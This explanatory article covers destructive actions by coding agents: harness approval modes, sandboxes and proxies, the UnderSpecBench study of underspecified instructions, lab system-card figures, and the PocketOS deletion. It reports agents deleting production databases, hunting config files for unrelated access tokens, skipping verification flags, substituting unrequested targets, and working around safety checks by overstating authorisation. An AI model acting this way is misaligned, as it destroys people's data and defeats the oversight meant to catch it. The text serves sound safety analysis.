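# Confirmation prompts and proxy enforcement as guards against destructive actions by coding agents

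## How a coding agent acts on files, databases and services

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor run an agent on a developer's own machine, where it edits files, runs programs, queries databases and manages cloud services. Some of these actions are destructive, meaning that they remove or overwrite data, or shut down a resource, and are hard or impossible to undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% were deletions. Among those that showed whether recovery was possible, the harm was wholly or partly permanent in 40%. People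 write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often agents cause harm.

Two safeguards are meant to stop a destructive action before it happens. A confirmation prompt is a request for a person to approve an action before it runs, and most coding agents include this feature. A proxy is a program outside the agent that receives its tool calls and forwards, holds or refuses each one according to a set of rules called a policy. Organisations have to add the proxy themselves. How much either safeguard can prevent depends on the route an action takes from the user's instruction to the data.

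### From an instruction to a change

The model in a coding agent only takes in and produces text. A second program, the harness, acts on files, databases and services. It sends the model the user's words and descriptions of the available tools, reads the model's reply, and runs whichever tool the model has called. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses, and a developer can switch the model inside them without changing anything else.

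Suppose a developer types "clear out the old test accounts". The harness passes this to the model, which responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In this case the tool is the shell, and the argument is a command that counts the rows in the accounts table. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or prompts the developer. If the command runs, a database client logs in with the password from the project's configuration file, and the harness adds the resulting count to the conversation. The model then produces another call, perhaps a `DELETE` statement covering every account older than some date. The database checks that the login has permission to delete rows from that table, then deletes them.

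Only that last step changes any data. The earlier steps pass text from one program to another, and something could inspect the request at each hand-over. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of proposal, execution and result, which repeats until the turn is complete. According to Zhong and colleagues, a session can run to hundreds of rounds. In the example, the developer wrote six words, and the model supplied the table, the cut-off date and the choice of database.

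### Four routes to the same data

The harness's developers write its built-in tools, mostly for reading, editing and searching files. Because the harness's code performs the operation, it can identify the exact file about to change and apply a rule to that path. But the set of tools is small and fixed, so the model uses the shell for almost everything else.

The shell tool runs any command the model writes, including `rm`, `git`, a database client, or a script the model has just produced. The harness passes the command to the operating system to execute. It can first compare the wording with a list of patterns (Codex shipped with 120 such rules when Zhong and colleagues examined it), but the wording does not reliably show what the command will do. A pattern that catches `rm` does not catch Python's `os.remove`, and an ordinary build command may run a script hidden in one of the project's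 dependencies. Rules on built-in tools also do not apply to the shell, so an agent that cannot open a file with the read tool can often print it with `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports.

A harness can run commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around files and network connections. The sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. Codex uses one by default, and the limits extend to any program a command starts, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Neither sandbox prevents deletions inside the boundary, so a command allowed to write to the project directory can also empty it.

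The third route is MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which agents discover and call tools offered by other programs, known as MCP servers. A database company, for example, might publish a server whose tools list tables, run queries and delete a database. The harness fetches the list of tools and shows it to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the call to the server, which makes the request to the service. The protocol is still changing. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026, and Codex CLI added support for that version in early August (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

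An MCP call is easier to judge than a shell command because it arrives with a tool name and separate arguments. A tool's author can label it as destructive, and Codex always requires approval for tools labelled this way, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This rule depends on accurate labelling. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers, and Anthropic notes that those on the developer's machine run with the user's full access. Codex users can confine an MCP server by wrapping it in Codex's sandbox command, as an example in Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) shows.

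Last, an agent can skip the prepared tools and send a request straight to a service's API, the address at which the service accepts instructions from programs. This takes one line of `curl` or a few lines of Python. The harness handles it as an ordinary shell command, with no tool name or destructive label attached. An agent might therefore be able to delete a hosted database through the vendor's MCP tool, the vendor's command-line program, or a raw API request. A rule on the MCP tool doesn't block the other two. A network limit could block the vendor's host altogether, but the address that accepts delete requests usually accepts read requests too, and the agent may need those for its work.

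### Whose name is on the request

A service allows or refuses a request based on the credential sent with it, such as a password, an access key, or a token from an earlier login. An agent on a developer's machine generally uses the developer's own credentials. Zhong and colleagues say that local agents run with the user's privileges, and Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that Claude Code connects to outside services "under your identity".

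A coding agent can get these credentials without the user providing them. According to Anthropic, even with Claude Code's sandbox on, commands can by default read most of the machine, including the files where SSH keys and Amazon cloud keys are usually stored, and they inherit any secrets in the program's environment variables. Users can block both kinds of access in the settings, but they have to know those settings exist.

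The service therefore receives a valid request from a known account. Unless the agent has its own identity, the credential doesn't show whether a person typed the command or a model generated it, and the service's log records the developer's name either way. The agent also has all of the developer's permissions, however narrow the task. If the developer can drop the production database, so can the agent, even when its task is to fix a failing test.

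### Approval modes and today's defaults

Before executing the model's request, the harness applies an approval mode, a setting that determines which actions need someone's consent. The two most documented harnesses offer roughly the same range of modes, though Codex splits it into separate settings for the sandbox and approvals.

| Before an action runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves most commands | Manual | `untrusted` approvals |
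| Work inside the project goes ahead; a person approves the rest | `acceptEdits` | `workspace-write` sandbox with `on-request` approvals (default) |
| A second model reviews what a person would otherwise approve | auto (default) | the same sandbox and approvals, with `auto_review` |
| No prompts; the agent stays within preset limits | `dontAsk` | `never` approvals, sandbox on |
| No prompts and almost no limits | `bypassPermissions` | `danger-full-access` sandbox with `never` approvals |

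Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a proposal but normally does not change the source code until the user accepts the proposal. Inside the working directory, the `acceptEdits` mode allows both file edits and the deletion commands `rm` and `rmdir` without a confirmation prompt.

Descriptions of Claude Code's defaults from early 2026 are now wrong. At that time, it asked the user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced an alternative on 24 March. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the built-in starting mode from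 version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and with every cloud provider.

Sessions instead start in Manual mode if the organisation has applied the configuration for US health-data rules, an administrator has turned off auto mode, or the model is too old to support it. Users who chose another default keep it. Scripted runs, which may be unattended, also start in Manual mode if no mode is set. In these runs, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

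For most Claude Code users, the confirmation prompt is now a fallback rather than the usual safeguard against destructive actions. Most file reads and edits in the working directory go ahead without review, and a classifier judges most other actions. Users see a prompt mainly when a rule requires one, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

According to its documentation as of June 2026, Codex by default edits files and runs commands freely in the project folder but still asks the user before writing elsewhere or using the network. The user can send these requests to a reviewing model instead, and Vaughan reports that the August release added a command-line flag, `--approve-for-me`, that does so for one session. Amazon's Kiro introduced a similar option on 10 November, according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026). Harnesses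 differed even before these changes. Zhong and colleagues compared six and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write inside the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first.

Even with prompts turned on, the user sees only a fraction of what the agent does. Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls in one week of interactive sessions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions that OpenAI published in April, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where no prompt would have appeared. Many users turn prompts off altogether. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, and Giri and Raina give 13.4% for the equivalent setting in Kiro. Both companies published these figures to argue for model review, but the figures come from their own usage data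 and there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

### Where a check can stand

Four things can stop a bad call between the instruction and the data: the model's own judgement, the harness, a proxy, and the service that holds the data.

The model can ask which accounts count as old, check what it would delete, or decline. Unlike the database, it has access to the conversation. An instruction such as "never touch production", written in a project file, works mainly by influencing the model's choices. Soldani classes such instructions as advisory, in contrast to permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. Zhong and colleagues count 38 reports in which the model ignored an explicit instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its context after the harness condensed a long session. Ji and colleagues point out that once the prompts are off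 and there are no other safeguards, the model's judgement is the only check left.

Permission rules, confirmation prompts, the classifier and the sandbox are all part of the harness, which receives each tool call before it runs and can ask the user to confirm it. The harness's weakness is that the person running the agent usually controls the settings, though an organisation can restrict the options. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes, which rules out full access.

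A proxy sits outside the agent, between the harness and the service. It runs as a separate program under its own policy and can act only on the calls that pass through it. All four routes end at the service, so a database that refuses deletions from a particular login refuses them however the request arrives. But the service has no access to the instruction, and it allows an agent using the developer's credential to do anything the developer could do.

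Writers often confuse checks in the harness with proxies, partly because of the terms the products use. Claude Code's sandbox includes a network proxy, and Codex has an optional one, but these compare a connection's destination with a list of permitted hosts. They do not receive tool calls or decide whether a given deletion should go ahead. The "LLM gateway or proxy" in Anthropic's documentation sits between the harness and the model. The classifier can also cause confusion because it now runs on Anthropic's servers in many sessions, but the check still belongs to the harness, since Claude Code requests the verdict and does the blocking.

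If a developer switches from Claude Code to another coding agent on the same machine with the same credentials, Claude Code's rules, prompts and classifier no longer apply. But a proxy that controls the only route to the database still applies the same policy, starting with the new agent's first call.

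## How an instruction that leaves the target open leads to deletions

The request to "clear out the old test accounts" did not specify the table, the cut-off date, whether to delete the accounts or merely close them, or whether to remove the orders attached to them. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open which operation the user means, which object it applies to, or how far it may reach. People often give each other such instructions because a colleague can fill the gaps from shared knowledge or ask. A coding agent can ask too. If it doesn't, it has only the conversation, the project's files and the output of its tools to go on, and if it guesses wrong and runs a destructive command, somebody loses data.

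### Operation, object and reach

An instruction can leave the operation, meaning what the user wants done, unclear. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting review). The agent took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The request could just as easily have meant rewriting the pull request's description.

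The object is the thing the operation applies to. Phrases such as "the old one" or "the stale config" often fit several candidates. Reach is how much the operation may affect and how hard the effect is to undo. A developer who complains that a web page is outdated might want one file removed from a cache, but an agent could purge the whole cache. In the PocketOS deletion, an agent working on a staging task destroyed a production database. Ji and colleagues also trace this deletion to a limit on reach that the instruction did not enforce.

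The three-part division comes from access control. In a model published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a system decides whether to authorise a request based on who is making it, the action, the object and the environment. In a coding session, the agent acting for the user always makes the request, so an instruction can leave out only the other three. Unlike an instruction, a request to an access-control system already specifies the action and object, so the agent has filled in any that were missing by the time it sends the request.

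When an instruction leaves the target open, the agent lists the candidates, picks the best matches by name, age or pattern, writes a command that identifies them exactly, and runs it. The uncertainty is all in choosing the candidates, and the command doesn't show it. For example, the `DELETE` statement for the test accounts includes a cut-off date without any sign that the date is a guess.

### Four other explanations for a destructive action

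Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. An agent can also misjudge how much an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and these redirect the agent to the attacker's task. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

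Underspecification is a property of the instruction, while Anthropic's four causes concern how the agent came to act. A vague instruction can therefore combine with any of the four, so underspecification doesn't belong on the list as a fifth. To judge how much the vagueness contributed, we can ask whether the agent would still have done the damage if the user had written a complete instruction.

In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Spelling out the target would not have changed either outcome, because the user's goal was already clear and the agent had met an obstacle. To forbid these overeager workarounds in advance, the user would have had to foresee them.

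An agent can also make an honest mistake when the instruction is precise. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which two uses of one variable name interfere with each other. If that is right, the agent deleted the directory because of a programming error, and a more detailed request would probably not have helped. The user's wording matters even less in an injection attack, because the attacker supplies the target. A misaligned agent might know which object the user meant and still delete a different one.

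Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart from a log, because either can produce the same command. The model's internal activity can sometimes distinguish them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. An agent that had only misjudged what a resource was for would not show this awareness.

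In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, which sit on a shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only their local copies. The request did not define "old" or say whether to include remote branches, whose deletion affects everyone who uses the repository. The case meets the test for underspecification because a more specific request, such as "Delete my local branches that are already merged", would have ruled out the agent's action.

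Anthropic attributes one deletion of remote branches, which followed a misread instruction, to overeagerness. That explanation is compatible with blaming the open-ended instruction, since the user left room for a wide reading and the agent acted on it without checking. The choice between the two explanations mostly affects whether the user is expected to write a fuller instruction or the developer to train the model to stop and ask.

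In the second case, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Overeagerness explains this less well, since the user did want a job cancelled and the agent tried to delete only one. It looks more like an honest mistake, although the agent was relying on the closest match and had no firm belief that the job was the right one. A job number in the request would have prevented the error, so it came almost entirely from the instruction leaving the target open.

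The agent might have found the missing detail itself, because a cluster normally records who submitted each job. The other agent could not have looked up what its user meant by "old". Some missing details can be found with a harmless query, while others are known only to the user. An agent that picks the likeliest candidate in both cases will sometimes delete the wrong thing.

### UnderSpecBench: 69 tasks in 32 wordings

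To measure how often agents guess, Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, released in July 2026. It contains 69 families of tasks from software operations, such as deleting stale branches, removing an unused dependency, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. They based each family on a published incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. The tasks that destroy data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its own production database in 2017. Going by their names, about half the families involve deleting, removing or cleaning something out, and the rest change settings, labels, deployments or traffic, so the results cover wrong actions in general, not only deletions.

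Each family comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts across the 69 families. Ji and colleagues wrote a fully explicit version by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of blast radius. At the clearest target level, the instruction gives an object's full and unique name, while the vaguer levels use phrases that fit several objects. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32, so differences in an agent's behaviour should come from the wording.

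Unlike the others, the blast-radius wordings leave nothing unspecified. They place the same operation on either a contained, low-impact system or a shared or production one, to test whether agents become more careful when an error would do more harm. The intent scale changes two things at once, because its vaguer levels both remove context and add hints of a production environment.

Every run took place in an isolated container, with the agent in fully autonomous mode and confirmation prompts switched off. Git, make and ordinary file operations were real, and package managers were partly real. Simulations replaced heavier services such as Kubernetes, accepting the same commands and producing the same kinds of output.

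A program then compared the state of files and services before and after the run with two lists for that task: the objects the agent should change, and everything it should leave alone. Scoring by side effects means that an agent gets no credit for describing its work well, and no language model has to judge whether an action was safe. The program looked for three things:

- **Intended action:** the agent performed the correct action on the correct object.
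- **Wrong target:** the agent acted on some other object, whether a protected one, one with a different owner or simply an incorrect one.
- **Overscope:** the agent's action went beyond the minimum the task required, for instance by reaching into another owner's area or by using a needlessly destructive command.

I, W and O stand for these findings. A run is a safe success when the agent did the right thing and nothing more (I ∧ ¬W ∧ ¬O), and it crosses a boundary when W ∨ O holds. An agent can make both errors at once. It can also overscope on the right target, for example by force-deleting the correct branch when an ordinary deletion would do.

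### How often the agents guessed

Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses. They ran all three models in OpenCode, an open harness, which shows how the models differ under the same conditions. They ran Claude Code and Codex with one model each, made by the same company as the harness.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, among runs that acted | Asked the user |
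|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The agents crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract reports the higher figures for "runs" without limiting them to those in which the agents acted, so a reader could easily mistake them for the share of all instructions that led to a boundary crossing.

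DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes in the table and also the most violations. It acted on 83% of the instructions, and its actions were right about as often as those of most of the others. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. In four of the five combinations, between 55.8% and 58.5% of actions crossed a boundary, so those four differed mainly in how often the agent stopped.

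The clarity of the target had by far the largest effect on whether an action was correct. In pooled results from all five combinations, counting only runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the object in full to 8.6% at the vaguest level. Wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and overscope rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. In the execution logs, agents inferred a plausible object from nearby context and acted on it without confirming which one the user meant.

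Part of that collapse is expected, because when a phrase fits several objects equally well, an agent that acts will usually pick the wrong one, however capable it is. The more important result is that the pooled rate of acting fell only from 70.9% with a fully named target to 59.5% with the vaguest wording. With the vaguest wording, Claude Code with Haiku still acted in 36.4% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 in 81.3%. DeepSeek-v4 contributed more of the scored runs, so the pooled figures somewhat overstate how readily a typical combination of tool and model acted.

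Vague intent did less harm than a vague target. As the intent grew vaguer, safe success among runs in which the agent acted fell from 50.9% to 29.4%, and wrong-target actions rose from 31.9% to 50.4%. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent can recover from loose phrasing when only one object fits, but has nothing to tie its action to when the target is missing. A user who will be exact about only one thing should therefore name the object. Even with the target fully named, the agent did too much to it in nearly a third of actions across all levels of intent clarity.

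Signs of a larger blast radius made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording placed the operation on a contained system and in 64.0% when it placed the same operation on a shared or production one. Safe success was 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. Hints of production may still matter in some cases, because the vaguer statements of intent also contained them and agents acted less on those.

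### When agents ask

An agent that doesn't act may have asked a useful question, or it may have stopped without telling the user what it needs. Ji and colleagues used a language model to sort runs that ended without action into questions, refusals and deferrals, where a deferral means the agent only analysed, planned or reported a dry run. A human annotator checked 100 of these labels, agreed with 85 and found seven too unclear to judge.

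Refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs for any combination. The rate of asking varied far more, mostly by model. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where 25.7% of its runs ended in a deferral. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool, but they did not test this by adding or removing such a tool.

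Agents asked the user more often as the target became vaguer, but the rise was not steady for intent. In Claude Code with Haiku, the rate of asking rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. It moved only from 42.0% to 47.1% between the two levels of blast radius. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about, because the agent can see, for example, three failed jobs and ask which one the user means. A very vague intention or a dangerous setting gives it no particular fact to ask for.

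An agent that asks questions only when it notices missing facts will not always pause before the deletions that most need it. If a request clearly names a target that is in production, the agent will notice nothing missing and go ahead.

### Bounded objects and shared infrastructure

The same vague wording led to very different results depending on what the task affected. In seven of the nine operational areas that Ji and colleagues studied, the correct action changes one bounded object, such as a ticket, a branch, a build folder or a stored file. Overscope in these areas ranged from 14.4% for project tickets to 37.6% for dependency settings. In the other two areas, the agent works through shared infrastructure that controls many things at once, and overscope was 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success was 24 to 35% in the first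 seven areas, and 16.6% and 12.6% in the other two.

They reason that deleting the wrong ticket affects only that ticket, whereas removing a temporary route, lengthening a quota or silencing one alert requires the agent to edit a mechanism that also serves other users. A slightly broad edit then changes behaviour for all of them. One of the tasks, purging a single path from a web cache, draws on the documentation for a Cloudflare command that purges everything.

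This comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of wordings because the tasks in the two groups differ in many ways besides the kind of object involved, which the researchers could not control. The figure for infrastructure is also uncertain. Ji and colleagues list seven task families in that area but count only three when discussing the study's limits, where they advise reading the result as a trend. Still, a difference this large suggests that wording alone does not determine how much damage a mistake does.

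UnderSpecBench provides little evidence of how often deletions happen in daily use. Two of its three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are the small versions in their families, and stronger models have since appeared. The agents ran without anyone to approve their commands, and each task counts only one action as safe, so an agent could lose credit for choosing a defensible alternative. Ji and colleagues call the benchmark a lower-bound stress test of autonomous work. Calling it a lower bound seems too confident, because a real environment might give an agent the context it needs to find the right object, or might expose more data when it fails. The design does measure well how changing only the wording of an instruction affects what agents do.

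### Destructive actions by newer models

AI laboratories' system cards contain more recent figures, although each laboratory writes and runs its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which evaluators place a user's changes and data in the workspace and check whether the model overwrites them during a task. On a scale where 1 means no overwriting, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The three newer models, from largest to smallest, scored 0.83 (Sol), 0.81 (Terra) and 0.73 (Luna). When the evaluators also required a correct result, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. The test is closer to a measure of carelessness than of guessing, because it concerns data the agent encounters while working more than a target the user failed to name.

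OpenAI had previously protected such data with extra instructions urging caution. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting it even without those instructions, while also making them more autonomous. One test environment in the same card treats it as a fault when an agent asks for confirmation of a task that is already clear. A model's developer has to discourage needless questions without discouraging those that would prevent the loss of a database, and UnderSpecBench suggests that agents do not reliably tell the two apart.

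OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests much closer to the problem of an instruction that leaves the target open. The evaluators placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and made sure that each task had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI then added a confirmation policy, which consists of instructions on when the model must pause for the user's approval. With this policy, which is on by default for users, the rate was 0.0% for Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models.

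These numbers are far below UnderSpecBench's, but the two sets of tests measure different things. OpenAI's tasks involve email, browsing, project management and sales software, where deletion is one of several hazards. Sol's most common failure without the policy was an unauthorised transaction, at 38.0%. Like any written instruction, the confirmation policy relies on the model's own judgement, and Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases with the policy in place. A result of zero on a limited set of tasks is good evidence of improvement, but rare failures could still occur.

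OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex. The model under test wrote a new final turn for each conversation, and a simulator supplied the tool results. A monitor then checked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Not all of these turns involved deletions. The four examples that OpenAI published involve a borrowed credential, an altered deployment safeguard, bypassed access controls and excessive permissions.

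Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This suspicion could have made Astra behave better than it would at work. But when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Openly stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though a model might suspect a test without writing so.

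*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, on a test of destructive actions in production settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. That helps a user who has written "never touch production" more than one who has written "clean up old branches" without stating a constraint. The same card reports rare cases in which the model worked around a safety check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar lapses affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

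Only one of the recent figures compares the two companies' models directly. On its internal test of computer use, which includes deleting data, OpenAI found 89% fewer unintended outcomes for Astra than for Sol and 74.7% fewer than for Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 had fewer than half as many as Sol. OpenAI designed the test and used it while developing Astra, so the size of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 deserves some caution. Even without that comparison, the newest models from both companies take far fewer destructive actions than models from a year earlier.

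An exact name protects a user's data only if the agent stops when it cannot find that name. OpenAI reports that, in its own use of Sol, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines and identified each one. Sol could not find those names in the namespace it searched, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected. The instruction had specified the operation, the objects and the reach, but Sol still substituted its own targets when the search failed, much as the other agent had done with "cancel my job".

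## Which destructive calls never meet a confirmation prompt

Sol's user could object only after the agent had started on the wrong virtual machines. A confirmation prompt lets the user object before the call runs. For the prompt to prevent a deletion, five conditions have to hold:

1. The call passes through the program that issues the prompt.
2. A person answers the prompt.
3. The prompt shows what the call will delete and how far the deletion extends.
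4. The person attends to the prompt closely enough to notice a mistake.
5. The answer binds the agent, so that after a refusal it cannot delete the same data another way.

A prompt stops a mistaken deletion only if all five conditions hold, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a prompt would stop only about 59% of mistaken deletions (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a call never reaches the prompt, or no person answers it, the prompt's wording and the reader's care make no difference.

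### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

PocketOS was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an access token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program.

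The agent then ran a single `curl` command that sent Railway's API the token, the volume's identifier and a `volumeDelete` instruction. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data, along with its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

When the agent called Railway's API to delete the volume, the API deleted it immediately, without requiring confirmation or offering a way to undo it. Customers can also delete volumes from Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public response, that the dashboard scheduled such deletions 48 hours ahead and let the customer undo them in the meantime.

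On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect vehicles. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

### Crane's account and Railway's

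The two accounts include the same command and agree that the token was valid and that the API carried out the request without a confirmation step. They differ on why this was possible.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives its holder full control, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one for domain changes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process made the broadest token the easiest to choose. But even the narrowest token he describes is limited to a project or one of its environments, not to a type of operation, so no available token would have restricted the agent to domain changes.

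Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the request triggered a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, though for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could restore anything.

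Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, and he considers Railway's failures arguably worse. In Abdelwahab's account, the API worked as designed and treated the agent's request like one from any automated deployment script. Both have a commercial reason to blame someone else. Many users on X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent this much access, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

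Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions whether Cursor displayed the `curl` command for approval, or which approval mode it was in. Crane's statement that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" suggests that nobody approved the command. We can be sure that Railway had no prompt on this route, but Cursor may have had one.

### How far the instruction was to blame

An ambiguous instruction played at most a small part in the PocketOS deletion. The task did not call for deleting anything, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. With a more precise description of the staging task, the agent would probably still have hit the credential mismatch and tried to get round it in the same way. The deletion was mainly a case of overeagerness, combined with a mistaken belief about what the volume contained.

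The instruction placed the work in staging but did not rule out resources that production also used, which is the gap in reach that Ji and colleagues identify. The agent already had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not asked for. As the agent quoted it, the rule referred to Git commands such as force-pushing, so it did not strictly cover a request to a hosting company.

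When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and would probably have written an equally fluent explanation if the cause had been different.

A confirmation prompt would very likely have worked here. Nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete any volume, so even a crude question about whether to delete one would have exposed the error. The question would have been much harder to answer correctly if the user had wanted to delete something and the agent had chosen the wrong target.

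### Three other deletions

That harder situation arose at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev (2026), described how Claude Code destroyed the course platform on 26 February. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to configuration files. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Terraform on his new laptop therefore treated the existing infrastructure as nonexistent and began to build it again.

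Fortune (2026) traced the loss to this setup mistake, but several later steps turned it into a deletion. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the agent reported it needed to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already creating the resources while he was still taking this in. A prompt at this point would have given him time to act on his suspicion.

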